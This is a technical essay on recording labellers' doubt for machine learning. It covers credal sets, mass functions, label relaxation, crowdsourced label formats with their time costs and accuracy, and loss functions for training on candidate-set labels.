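A confidence grade covers only the chosen class, but a soft label needs a probability for every class, even those on which the labeller has no view. A credal set can leave the probabilities of those classes unspecified, because it contains every distribution that fits what the labeller said. It is also convex, meaning that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

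Candidate sets and soft labels are both credal sets. Ticking wolf and dog, meaning "one of these", allows every split of probability between the two. The personal distribution (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) is a credal set with one member. An answer such as "at least 55% wolf" allows that distribution, but also (0.55, 0, 0, 0.45) and certainty that the animal is a wolf. The table gives the lowest and highest probability that each answer allows.

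| Answer | Wolf | Dog | Coyote | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wolf or dog" | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking: wolf, dog, coyote, fox | 0.25 to 1 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.25 |
| "At least 55% wolf" | 0.55 to 1 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Personal distribution | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 |

*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes two extremes, a hard label, which is the single distribution (1, 0, 0, 0), and the set of all distributions, which expresses complete ignorance. A wider set gives a model less information but is more likely to include the truth, as when a labeller ticks more boxes.

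A credal set can also represent the judgements of several labellers. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) form the set from all mixtures of the labellers' distributions. They prove that when everyone labels the same kind of items, the width of this set equals the disagreement rate of the two labellers who differ most. If that pair gives different hard labels to 18 of every 100 photos, the width is 0.18. A project can therefore measure the width directly, but one careless labeller can make it large.

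### Ignorance and a known 50/50 split

Suppose a project has stored (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for two photos. The first is dark, and an experienced labeller knows that half the animals with this outline are wolves. The second is sharp, but its labeller has never learned to tell a wolf from a large dog.

*Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same contrast with a coin toss and a Finnish word that means either "heads" or "tails". Researchers call uncertainty about the toss aleatoric, because nobody can find out how the coin will land, and uncertainty about the word epistemic, because anyone can look it up.

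The difference matters when the project can pay to learn more. Say a wrong label costs $4 and a zoologist's opinion costs $1. Guessing costs $2 on average for either photo. The zoologist will recognise the animal in the sharp photo, so asking her cuts the cost to $1. She can only guess at the dark one, so asking her raises the cost to $3. If the second labeller had ticked "wolf or dog" instead of giving an even split, the project would have had a reason to send the zoologist the sharp photo and not the dark one.

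If the project has to guess at once, the difference doesn't matter, because a coin toss picks the right label half the time for both photos. A wide set also doesn't prove that an expert would help, because a beginner who sees the dark photo will tick both boxes too.

In **active learning**, a model repeatedly chooses which item people should label next, so separating ignorance from chance should help. Hoarau and colleagues scored items by a weighted mix of conflict between nearby labels and ignorance, which includes any doubt the labellers expressed. On 15 small datasets, they compared this method with random choice and with the usual method of choosing the item the model is least sure about. Their method did best on ten, but only four of those leads were statistically significant. They gave ignorance only 20% of the weight because that figure worked best on the same datasets, which biases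 the result in their method's favour.

Only one of the 15 datasets, with 200 items from two dog breeds, had labels in which people expressed their doubts. On that dataset, the new method reached 99% of the full accuracy with 82% fewer labels, compared with 62% fewer for the usual method.

However, in a larger benchmark, reported in *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that choosing items by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by ignorance alone on tabular data, and did at least as well on CIFAR-10. They suggest that poor estimates of the model's ignorance may explain this. They did not measure the labellers' ignorance. The case for recording ignorance is therefore stronger for deciding when to call an expert than for choosing what a model should learn from next.

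### A mass for "wolf or dog, fairly sure"

A labeller may tick wolf and dog and add that she is fairly sure one of them is right. Belief-function theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can record both her choice and her confidence in it. A **mass function** divides one unit of belief among sets of classes, whereas a soft label divides it among single classes. If "fairly sure" counts as 0.7, the set {wolf, dog} gets 0.7 and the set of all four classes gets the other 0.3.

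The labeller has not committed the 0.3 of belief to any answer, so it does not mean a 30% chance of a coyote or fox. The animal could still turn out to be a wolf. Each possible answer therefore has two numbers. Its **belief** is the total mass of the groups that lie entirely inside it, and its **plausibility** is the total mass of the groups that overlap it.

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
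| Wolf | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Wolf or dog | 0.7 | 1 |
| Coyote | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.3 |

These are the lowest and highest probabilities in a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives wolf and dog a combined probability of at least 0.7. The labeller has set a lower bound for the pair without saying how to divide the probability between them. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) notes that not every range of probabilities comes from a mass function, so some credal sets have no matching mass function.

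Mass functions are useful for combining answers. Suppose a second labeller says "wolf or coyote" with a mass of 0.6, leaving 0.4 on all four classes. A rule described in *Une mesure d'expertise pour le crowdsourcing* (2017) multiplies the masses of each pair of groups and assigns the product to the classes both groups share. Wolf alone gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although neither labeller put any mass on wolf alone. The rest goes to {wolf, dog} (0.28), {wolf, coyote} (0.18) and all four classes (0.12).

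Multiplying the masses treats the two answers as independent evidence, but labellers who see the same photo mostly share their evidence. Hoarau and colleagues suggest averaging them instead when answers are not independent. In this example the average puts 0.35 on {wolf, dog}, 0.30 on {wolf, coyote} and 0.35 on all four classes, so the belief in wolf alone stays at zero.

Software that needs a single distribution can divide each mass equally among the members of its group, which gives the **pignistic probability**. The first labeller's answer becomes 0.425 each for wolf and dog and 0.075 each for coyote and fox. The even split again makes the result depend on how the project divides its classes, so it is better to store the masses and convert them only when a decision is needed.

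### What labellers did with the freedom

Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues (2022), in *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values*, asked people in France to name the bird in a photo and built six datasets from the answers. People chose from a list of names that always included the correct one. For four of the datasets, they could choose several names, and the researchers told them they would lose nothing by being imprecise or uncertain.

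| Dataset | Names on the list | Could choose several | People | Answers | Answers with several names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many species, precise | 5 | No | 100 | 5,000 | – |
| Many species, imprecise | 5 | Yes | 100 | 5,000 | 57% |
| Ten species, precise | 10 | No | 50 | 2,500 | – |
| Ten species, imprecise | 10 | Yes, up to 5 | 50 | 2,500 | 56% |
| Ten species, with revision | 10 | Yes | 51 | 2,990 | 45% |
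| Ten species, for machine learning | 10 | Yes | 52 | 1,515 | 58% |

The ten species included groups that are easy to confuse, such as the carrion crow, rook, raven and jackdaw. After each choice, people graded their certainty on a seven-step scale from "totally uncertain" to "totally certain".

People often gave several names, and when they did, they gave two on average. These photos were hard for most people, so an easier task would probably produce fewer sets. The researchers had rated the difficulty of the many-species questions in advance, but their ratings did not correlate with the questions' actual difficulty. A project may therefore struggle to predict which items need a format that allows several answers.

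In the last two datasets, people who had named one bird without being totally certain could then add others, and those who had named several could drop some. In the first of these two datasets, people widened their answer on 88 of 461 occasions (19%) and narrowed it on 352 of 1,066 (33%). They may have narrowed their answers partly because they reconsidered the bird and partly because they were asked again.

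The certainty grades record information that the sets lack. In the machine-learning dataset, people were "totally certain" of 389 answers, but only 186 of those named a single bird. In the other 203, they were sure that the right bird was among several. A form that allowed only one label and one confidence rating could not have recorded that. *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor* (2023) reports that a crowdsourcing study confirmed a related hypothesis, that people are more certain when their answers are less precise, though feeling more certain doesn't necessarily mean being right more often.

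Thierry and colleagues convert a grade c into a mass with the formula (c − 1)/6, so "rather certain", the fifth step, becomes 0.67 and "totally certain" becomes 1. The formula treats the steps as equally spaced, but the steps of an ordinal scale need not be. Of the 186 answers that named one bird and were graded "totally certain", 91% were correct, so a mass of 0.91 would fit the evidence better than 1.

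The same problem affects their suggestion for revised answers. Suppose a labeller first says "wolf or dog" with a mass of 0.83, then narrows it to "wolf" with a mass of 0.50. Giving the two answers equal weight puts 0.42 on the pair, 0.25 on wolf and 0.33 on all four classes. The belief in "wolf or dog" falls from 0.83 to 0.67, although the labeller never took that answer back. Putting 0.50 on wolf, 0.33 on the pair and 0.17 on all four classes would keep the belief in "wolf or dog" at 0.83 and the belief in "wolf" at 0.50.

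### Turning an ordinary label into a bound

Most datasets contain only hard labels, but researchers have found ways to build credal sets from them. These methods start from **label smoothing**, a standard way to make models less overconfident, which takes a little probability from the chosen class and spreads it equally over all the classes. With 10% smoothing, "wolf" becomes (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). The loss then penalises a prediction of 0.99 for wolf as overconfident, even when the photo is perfectly clear.

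Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, replace that single target with a bound, such as "at least 90% wolf". The loss is zero for any prediction that satisfies the bound. For any other prediction, the loss is the KL divergence from the nearest allowed distribution, which gives wolf exactly 90% and divides the rest in the same proportions as the prediction does. Developers also use this optimistic loss for plain candidate sets.

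If the probability of wolf must be at least 0.55, a model that predicts 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 for wolf, dog, coyote and fox incurs no penalty. If it predicts 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the nearest allowed distribution is (0.55, 0.225, 0.15, 0.075) and the penalty is about 0.046.

Lienen and Hüllermeier compared relaxation with smoothing on four image datasets, using three kinds of network on the two harder ones, for eight comparisons in all. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When they tuned both methods for calibration, relaxation had the smaller error in seven of the eight comparisons. The clearest difference was 1.7 percentage points with relaxation against 5.3 with smoothing. Smoothing was slightly more accurate in all eight, by at most 0.8 points. Relaxation therefore suits projects that need trustworthy probabilities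 more than a small gain in accuracy.

These bounds don't reflect any labeller's doubt, because the same setting applies to every image in the dataset, whether clear or blurred. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) uses the model's predictions during training to adjust each item's label. If a person labelled a photo "dog" but the model gives "wolf" a probability above a chosen threshold, the method treats both classes as fully possible. The original label stays in the set in case the model is wrong.

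### Training for the best and the worst case

*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) starts from soft labels instead. Its method keeps the probability of the most likely class as a lower bound and leaves the remaining probability unassigned, so the soft label (0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0) becomes "at least 55% wolf".

Their **pessimistic-optimistic classifier** is a neural network with two outputs that share most of the network. The optimistic output is trained against the distribution in the credal set that gives it the lowest cross-entropy, and the pessimistic output against the one that gives it the highest. Both distributions are easy to find, because the first assigns all the probability left open by the label to the class with the highest predicted probability, and the second assigns it to the class with the lowest.

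Suppose both outputs predict 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The open probability is 0.45.

| Target | Wolf | Dog | Coyote | Fox | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Original soft label | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Worst case | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.63 |

The worst case gives 0.45 to the fox, which the labeller had ruled out. If the credal set also kept the fox at zero, the worst case would move to the coyote and the cross-entropy would fall to 1.13. Leaving out that condition makes the method simpler but discards the part of the answer that the labeller was surest about.

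If the network were trained on only this photo, the optimistic output would converge to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the pessimistic one to (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). Neither output would show the labeller's preference for dog over fox, so the network has to use other photos to learn that wolves look more like dogs than like foxes.

The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures uncertainty. In the one-photo case the distance is 0.45, which equals the amount the label left open. A user can have the model refer an item to a person when the distance is large.

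Wang and Chau trained the classifier on the CIFAR-10H votes and compared it with six other methods that estimate uncertainty. The classifier and an ensemble of five separately trained networks were both 87.0% accurate, but the classifier had a lower calibration error, at 2.9 points against 4.3. Two other methods had calibration errors of about one point but were less accurate. When the models could abstain on the items with the most uncertain predictions, the new classifier came second by a tenth of a point.

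The classifier did better when the soft labels came from another model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy was 77.2% with labels from one such model, about four percentage points above the next best method. Wang and Chau also combine accuracy, calibration and the usefulness of the uncertainty estimates in a single score. Their classifier had the best score on all three sets of human votes. The score rescales each measure between the best and worst methods compared, so it depends on which methods are included. The other methods were trained on the original soft labels but also differ in design, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from the bound itself.

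### Whether the set contains the truth

A bound made from votes can make disagreement look like ignorance. If a thousand people split evenly between wolf and dog, their votes give a very precise estimate of the crowd distribution. Wang and Chau's method turns it into "at least 50% wolf" or "at least 50% dog", either of which is a wide set. If three people all say "wolf", the estimate is much less precise, but the bound is 100% and the set shrinks to a single point. The width of the set depends on how the votes split, not on how many there were.

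This also weakens the theory. Wang and Chau prove a limit on how much worse their averaged prediction can be than the best ordinary model of the same design. The limit grows with the average width of the sets. The proof assumes that every set contains the true distribution, meaning the share of all possible labellers who would give each answer. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail when votes are limited.

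The winning class's share of the votes is often too high to be a correct lower bound on that class's probability. Suppose 60% of all possible labellers would say cat and the rest dog. Five votes give a correct bound only when they split 3 to 2 for cat, which happens about a third of the time. Four or five votes for cat make the bound too high, and a majority for dog puts it on the wrong class. More votes don't solve this, because even in a large sample the winning share is too high about half the time. Lowering the bound by two standard errors, or about 14 percentage points with 50 votes, would make it correct nearly always. With five votes, the same correction is about 44 points, which leaves little information in the bound.

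Sets that a model builds for itself have the same weakness. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* labels images from the model's own predictions, and *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) objects that this method does not guarantee the quality of its sets. Hofman and colleagues tested whether the credal sets that several models predicted for CIFAR-10H images contained the distribution of the actual votes. The sets contained it more often only when they were larger.

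Asking labellers directly would avoid some of these problems, but few projects have tried it. Hoarau and colleagues say such datasets are rare, hard to collect and very noisy. The four bird datasets with several names per answer contain about 12,000 answers from 253 people, who gave sets and grades but no bounds such as "at least 55%". Stated bounds may be no more reliable than stated probabilities, because people's numerical ranges are often too narrow and their lower and upper probabilities change with how the options are grouped.

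A set with a grade is probably easier to ask for. The labeller ticks the possible classes and says how sure they are that the right one is among them, without having to divide probability between wolf and dog. As with other confidence grades, the project can then use items with known answers to replace the grade with a measured number, which becomes the mass on the set.

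## What each format costs to collect

A labeller takes longer to tick two classes and grade the pair than to pick a single class, but the project may then need fewer labellers per item. The best measure of a format's cost is therefore the total labeller time needed to reach a given accuracy. Time is a reasonable proxy for money when a project pays everyone the same hourly rate.

Suppose ten hard labels per photo give acceptable accuracy, and six candidate sets do equally well. The sets save time only if each takes less than 10/6, or about 1.67, times as long as a hard label.

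Counting only the labellers can be misleading when each one answers several questions. Pavlovic and colleagues used about six people per image, which they describe as an order of magnitude fewer labels than in earlier work. But each person answered ten questions, making about 60 answers per image, more than the 51 votes in CIFAR-10H. Those 60 answers may still take less time to collect than 51 separate votes, because someone already looking at a digit can answer quickly, but we can't tell from the number of people alone.

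### The price of a precise crowd distribution

Crowd distributions take many votes per item because a share based on only a few is imprecise. If a share p of all possible labellers would choose a class, the share among n of them has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error for a true share of 0.6 and the time needed to label 10,000 photos at five seconds per vote.

| Votes per photo | Typical error in the share | Labelling time |
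|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 83 hours |
| 10 | 0.15 | 139 hours |
| 50 | 0.07 | 694 hours |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1,389 hours |

Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Rare answers are often missed altogether. If 2% of labellers would say "coyote", six votes will include no "coyote" 89% of the time, and 50 votes will include none 36% of the time.

Richer answers can reduce the error because each one carries more information. Suppose half of all labellers give "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, so the average is 0.6. If six labellers state their probabilities, the average of their answers has a typical error of 0.08. If they vote instead, the first half choose cat and the second half don't, and it takes about 38 votes to get an error that small. The share of votes for cat also approaches 0.5 instead of 0.6, however many votes are collected. This is the best case for richer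 answers, since it assumes that people state their beliefs accurately.

Collecting more votes can increase the errors that labellers share. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of three, five or seven students raised the miss rate, because most votes on cancerous cells were already wrong.

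### Eight formats on the same faces

In 2019, Chung, Song and colleagues, in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, compared eight formats by the labeller time they needed. They chose 40 photos of ambiguous facial expressions and had 1,960 workers on Mechanical Turk judge how positive or negative each emotion was, using five ordered labels. Each worker used one format for about five faces, and every format received 30 answers per face. Workers answered in one of four ways:

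- choosing a single label
- ticking every plausible label
- ticking the plausible labels in order, from most to least plausible
- spreading 100 tokens over the labels

For each of these, one group gave their own view, and another group guessed how 100 workers would answer if each chose one label. A worker who thinks a face looks sad may still know that many people would call it neutral, so a guess about others could include answers that the worker would not give.

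To score the formats, the researchers built a reference distribution for each face from 50 single choices by a separate group of workers. They excluded workers who misjudged obviously positive or negative faces, and dropped answers that contradicted the worker's written reason. They then compared each format's distribution with the reference using the **Wasserstein distance**, which measures how much probability has to move along the scale and how far. Moving 0.4 of the probability by one step gives a distance of 0.4, or 0.8 for two steps. The reference is itself slightly uncertain, since distributions made by redrawing the 50 votes at random from the originals were 0.11 away from it on average.

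Individual answers in all six richer formats were closer to the reference than those in the two single-label formats, and so were averages of two or three answers. With ten or more answers per face, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The more detailed answers also took longer to give. When the researchers gave every format the time needed for four single labels, only the two formats that allowed several ticks beat single labels, while rankings and tokens did not.

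The researchers also worked out how many sets of ticks it took to do significantly better than ten single labels. When workers ticked their own views, eight sets per face were enough, which saved 3.2% of the time. When they ticked every label they thought others would choose, six were enough, which saved 21.4% of the time and took 40% fewer workers. These figures imply that ticking took about 1.21 times as long as a single label for a worker's own view, and 1.31 times as long for a guess about others. The saving for own views was small because eight sets of ticks take as long as ten single labels once each set takes 1.25 times as long as a label.

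The evidence for asking labellers to guess about others is weaker than the evidence for ticking. When labelling took as long as four single labels, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of ticks. Guessing about others didn't significantly improve individual answers in the other three formats either.

All the richer formats helped most on the faces that the crowd disagreed about most. The researchers had picked the 40 most ambiguous of 2,052 photos, so the saving should be smaller in a project where most items are clear.

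### Where the tokens went wrong

Workers who assigned tokens were slightly better than those who ticked boxes at identifying the labels that appeared in the reference, at least when they gave their own views. They also put the labels in about the same order as workers who ranked them, but they placed too many tokens on too few labels.

Chung and colleagues measured how unevenly workers spread their tokens using the Gini coefficient, which for five labels is 0 when the tokens are spread evenly and 0.8 when they are all on one label. Token users averaged 0.62, the value for a split of 65, 25 and 10. The average was nearly the same for faces on which the crowd mostly agreed and faces on which it was divided. The researchers suggest that people notice one interpretation first and then favour it, but they did not record the order in which workers chose the labels.

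The researchers split the probability evenly among the labels each worker ticked, which misstates the belief of anyone who favoured one of them. Ticks still worked better than tokens, probably in part because averaging several people's ticks restores some of the detail. If one worker ticks the second and third labels and another ticks the third and fourth, the averages for the three labels are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, although neither worker gave a weight.

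### How far the faces result carries

Because the reference came from single choices, it should favour single labels in the long run. With enough votes, single labels will match it, while other formats may converge to a different distribution. This disadvantage makes the early lead of the ticks more convincing.

But because the reference is the votes of many people, the experiment measures how well a few workers predict those votes rather than how well they record their own doubt. If people see a face differently, each may be surer than the crowd as a whole, and tokens that look too concentrated may describe their beliefs correctly. That can't explain why tokens were just as concentrated when workers used them to guess how 100 others would vote.

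The ordered labels probably helped the ticks too. People who are unsure about a face usually hesitate between neighbouring labels, so their ticks overlap in a predictable way, and the Wasserstein distance penalises a near miss only lightly. Labels such as wolf, dog, coyote and fox have no order, so they would not offer this advantage.

The time saving is even less certain to carry over to other tasks. The average pay implies that workers spent about eight minutes on five faces, including the instructions, a quiz and a written reason for every answer, so an extra tick added little time. In a quick task where a hard label takes three seconds and a set takes six, six sets would take longer (36 seconds) than ten hard labels (30 seconds).

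Chung and colleagues recommend their approach for tasks where people disagree mainly because the data is ambiguous. Someone with strong political opinions may be unable to guess how others would judge a speech, and someone who knows no law can't guess how lawyers would label a court decision.

### Candidate voting with simulated labellers

Candidate sets may reduce the number of labellers needed further when the aim is to find one correct class. In *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018) proposed **candidate voting**, in which each labeller divides one vote equally among the classes they tick, so ticking wolf and dog gives each half a vote. They expected candidate sets to need fewer labellers than hard labels, and the advantage to grow with harder items, more classes and more hesitant labellers.

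The test used simulated labellers. The simulation gives each item a probability distribution over the classes that represents its difficulty, and the most probable class is the correct one. It then gives each labeller a personal version of that distribution. A hard label is one random draw from the labeller's version, and a candidate set contains the distinct classes from several draws.

All four expectations held in the simulation. With 32 classes, five labellers who gave sets made about as few errors as 15 who gave hard labels on easy items, and about as few as 20 on hard items. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues also based item difficulty on a model's predictions for five real datasets. With moderately hesitant labellers and the largest sets tested, four labellers who gave sets made fewer errors than eight who gave hard labels on four of the datasets. On handwritten digits, for example, the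 error rate was 18.4% with sets and 21.5% with hard labels.

Candidate sets did less well when items were easy but labellers were extremely hesitant. The labellers all ticked the same few likely classes, so the vote tied and the simulation picked a winner at random.

The design exaggerates the advantage of sets because it simulates a hard label with one draw from the labeller's probabilities and a set with several. For example, a simulated labeller might give wolf, dog, coyote and fox probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 and 0. When asked for a hard label, this labeller says "wolf" only 55% of the time, whereas a real person with the same beliefs would nearly always say it. A set made from five draws includes wolf 98% of the time.

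The simulation also doesn't account for labelling time. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues cite a workshop paper in which people answered faster with tick boxes than with a single choice, but the timings for the faces suggest the opposite. Ticking may be quicker when it spares the labeller a hard decision between two classes, and slower when the labeller has to consider every class on the list.

### Confidence and bets for sound recordings

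When a question has only two answers, someone who ticks both "yes" and "no" records 50%, and has no way to record 60% or 90%. In *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022) therefore tested two other ways to record doubt. They asked 300 people whether ten-second street recordings contained a jackhammer. They had mixed the recordings themselves, so they knew the right answers, and they added drills and idling engines to make the task harder. Each person heard 20 recordings, and each recording got ten answers per format.

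One group only answered yes or no. A second group also gave their confidence, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. A third group answered and then made five bets, each a choice between winning a bonus if their answer was right and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. That chance rose from 50% to 90% over the five bets. Someone who bets on their own answer over the 50% and 60% lotteries but prefers the 70% lottery is between 60% and 70% sure, so the researchers recorded 65%.

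| Format | Median time per recording | Mean time per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 19.6 s | 25.2 s |
| Yes or no, with confidence | 23.0 s | 25.1 s |
| Yes or no, with bets | 21.6 s | 19.7 s |

Confidence raised the median time by 17% and betting raised it by 10%, but betting had the lowest mean time of any format. The software had failed to record times for these two formats, so the researchers later timed 20 more people on each. The extra time was probably small, but these figures can't show which format was quickest.

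Both confidence questions made the yes/no answers more accurate. The researchers think the extra step made labellers pay more attention, and it also let them change their answer. They estimate that it took about 10% more time and improved quality as much as adding a second labeller to each recording, which would double the time. With only a few labellers per recording, the two ways of recording confidence did about equally well, but with more labellers the bets produced better averages.

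The percentage is low because everyone has to listen for ten seconds before answering. Betting added about two seconds per recording. If a photo takes two seconds to label, adding two more would double the time. Méndez Méndez and colleagues recommend their formats mainly for slow material such as audio, video and long texts.

### Yes/no answers and probabilities for blood cells

Exact probabilities did better with white blood cells than with faces. In the talk *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues described an experiment with 400 Mechanical Turk workers, who practised with feedback and then judged 100 images each. Half answered yes or no when asked whether a cell was cancerous, and half gave the probability that it was. Individual workers in both groups were right 66.3% of the time, counting any probability above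 50% as a yes. The majority yes/no answer was right for 82.9% of the images and the average probability for 88.2%, so averaging probabilities removed almost a third of the crowd's errors.

Averaging labellers' probabilities can be more accurate than taking a vote because it gives more influence to labellers who are surer. If three labellers put the chance of cancer at 45%, 40% and 95%, the vote is two to one against cancer, but the average is 60%. Averaging helps as long as confident labellers are right more often.

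Recalibration can make stated probabilities more useful. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, correct each person's probabilities with a formula that they fit to that person's answers on cells with known labels. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of corrected probability = α × log-odds of stated probability + β

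An α below 1 corrects overconfidence. If α is 0.5 and β is 0, a stated 80% becomes 67%. The term β shifts all of a person's answers towards yes or no.

The field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias* tested a harder case, where only 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Its 290 participants competed for prizes and gave either yes/no answers or probabilities on a slider. When the feedback images had the same 20% rate, combining nine yes/no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine unadjusted probabilities missed far fewer. Correcting each person's probabilities separately raised the miss rate to about 55%, because it pushed the answers too far towards "no". A further correction to the group's average lowered the miss rate to 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells.

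Recalibration requires items with known answers. In the contests, a third of the images were of this kind, so participants judged 300 images for every 200 new ones. Many projects include such items anyway, to check labellers or to pay them for honest ticks, and can recalibrate with little extra work. Epping and colleagues also found a remedy that adds no questions. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

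Reaching a given accuracy took fewer probabilities than yes/no answers, but setting a slider takes longer than clicking a button. Neither the talk nor the field experiment gives response times, so the time saved, if any, is unknown.

### Why numbers worked for cells but not for faces

In all of these comparisons, at least one format for expressing doubt drew more information from each labeller than choosing a single label did. The gains were largest when each item had few labellers and the material was ambiguous. Results for exact numbers varied between experiments, and differences between the tasks could explain this in several ways.

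The cell experiments had a correct answer for each image, and the researchers mostly checked which side of 50% the crowd's average fell on. If the cell is cancerous, a labeller who says 95% when 70% would be right does not harm that result. The same exaggeration distorts an estimate of how a crowd divides, which was the target for the faces. Cell labellers also gave only one number, while labellers with tokens had to divide 100 among five labels. The cell labellers practised with feedback, which the workers who judged faces did not get.

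A project that needs one correct answer to a yes/no question therefore has good reason to try probabilities, especially if it already has items with known answers. A project that needs a crowd distribution over several classes should try ticks first. In either case, a short pilot should record the time per answer, because halving the number of labellers saves no labelling time if each answer takes twice as long. Smyth and colleagues' students took about two and a half times as long to answer separate yes/no questions for each class as to complete a tick list, so the separate questions would have to cut the number of labellers by more than 60% to save time.

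| Study | Format | Time per answer | Labellers per item | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Several labels, own view | About 1.21 times a single label | 8 instead of 10 | Distance from 50 single choices |
| Chung and colleagues | Several labels, guess about others | About 1.31 times a single label | 6 instead of 10 | Distance from 50 single choices |
| Chung and colleagues | Ranking or 100 tokens | Longer than a single label | No advantage for the same total time | Distance from 50 single choices |
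| Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues | Candidate sets, simulated | Not measured | 4 did better than 8 on four of five datasets | Wrong final labels |
| Méndez Méndez and colleagues | Yes/no with confidence or bets | 23.0 s or 21.6 s, against 19.6 s for yes/no | About 1 instead of 2 | Jackhammers correctly identified |
| Epping and colleagues, talk | Probability instead of yes/no | Not reported | Fewer for the same accuracy | Cells correctly classified |
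| Epping and colleagues, field experiment | Recalibrated probability instead of yes/no | Not reported | 9 for both formats | Cancerous cells missed: 9% against 28% |

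## Training on candidate sets

Candidate sets can save labelling time, but this only helps if developers can train a good model on them. A model that identifies animals has to assign one animal to each new photo, even if many of its training photos have two or more ticks. Researchers call learning from such labels **partial-label learning** or superset learning. They treat the ticked classes as an epistemic set, in which only one class is right, and usually assume that the right class is ticked.

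Candidate sets can also come from sources other than labellers. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, trained a model to name the characters in the TV series *Lost*. The screenplay showed who was in each scene but not whose face was whose, so the candidate set for each face was everyone in the scene. Over 16 episodes, the model misnamed 6% of faces when there were eight possible names and 13% when there were 32.

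### Three penalties for one prediction

If the right class is known, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a labeller ticks wolf and dog, and the model predicts 0.60 for wolf, 0.20 for dog, 0.15 for coyote and 0.05 for fox. The penalty would be −ln 0.60 = 0.51 if the animal is a wolf and −ln 0.20 = 1.61 if it is a dog. Developers can combine these in several ways:

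- **Average over the candidates:** (0.51 + 1.61)/2 = 1.06.
- **Best candidate alone:** the smaller penalty, 0.51. Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, proposes this loss because the candidate that fits the model best is the most plausible one, given the model.
- **Summed probability:** the ticks mean "wolf or dog", which the model gives a probability of 0.80, so the penalty is −ln 0.80 = 0.22.

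These losses train the model towards different target probabilities. A neural network calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes a score in proportion to the target probability minus the predicted one. The average has the same effect as a target of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the best candidate has the same effect as a target of (1, 0, 0, 0). The summed probability divides the target between wolf and dog in proportion to their current predicted probabilities, which gives (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0).

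| Loss | Penalty | Change in wolf score | Change in dog score | Result of training on this photo alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.06 | −0.10 | +0.30 | 50% wolf, 50% dog |
| Best candidate | 0.51 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 100% wolf |
| Summed probability | 0.22 | +0.15 | +0.05 | Wolf or dog, with wolf well ahead |

All three losses lower the scores for coyote and fox. The average also favours an even split between wolf and dog. If the model became almost certain of wolf, with 0.98 for wolf and 0.01 for dog, the average loss would rise from 1.06 to 2.31, even if the animal is a wolf. The best-candidate loss rewards raising the probability of whichever candidate is ahead. The summed-probability loss rewards only moving probability from the unticked classes to the candidates, so a prediction of 0.40 for each candidate would also give a loss of 0.22. When the target is a plain candidate set,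 the credal-target loss that measures the distance to the nearest allowed distribution equals the summed-probability loss.

Seo and Huh (2020), in *On the Power of Deep but Naive Partial Label Learning*, describe the summed-probability loss as almost identical to the average, but the table shows that the two losses can push the wolf score in opposite directions. Seo and Huh used the summed probability in their experiments. On four datasets with candidate sets from sources such as captions, it had the best average rank among twelve methods, several of them much more complicated.

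Cour and colleagues reduce the bias towards doubt that comes from averaging penalties by averaging the scores first and then calculating a single penalty. Suppose the scores are 2 for wolf and −1 for dog, and the penalty is (1 − score)² for any score below 1 and zero otherwise. The separate penalties are 0 and 4, which average 2. The average score is 0.5, which gives a penalty of only 0.25, so the model is penalised much less for scoring wolf above dog.

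*In all Likelihoods* (Rodemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) also mentions pessimistic methods, which use the candidate that fits worst. The penalty here would be 1.61, and training on this photo alone would again end in an even split.

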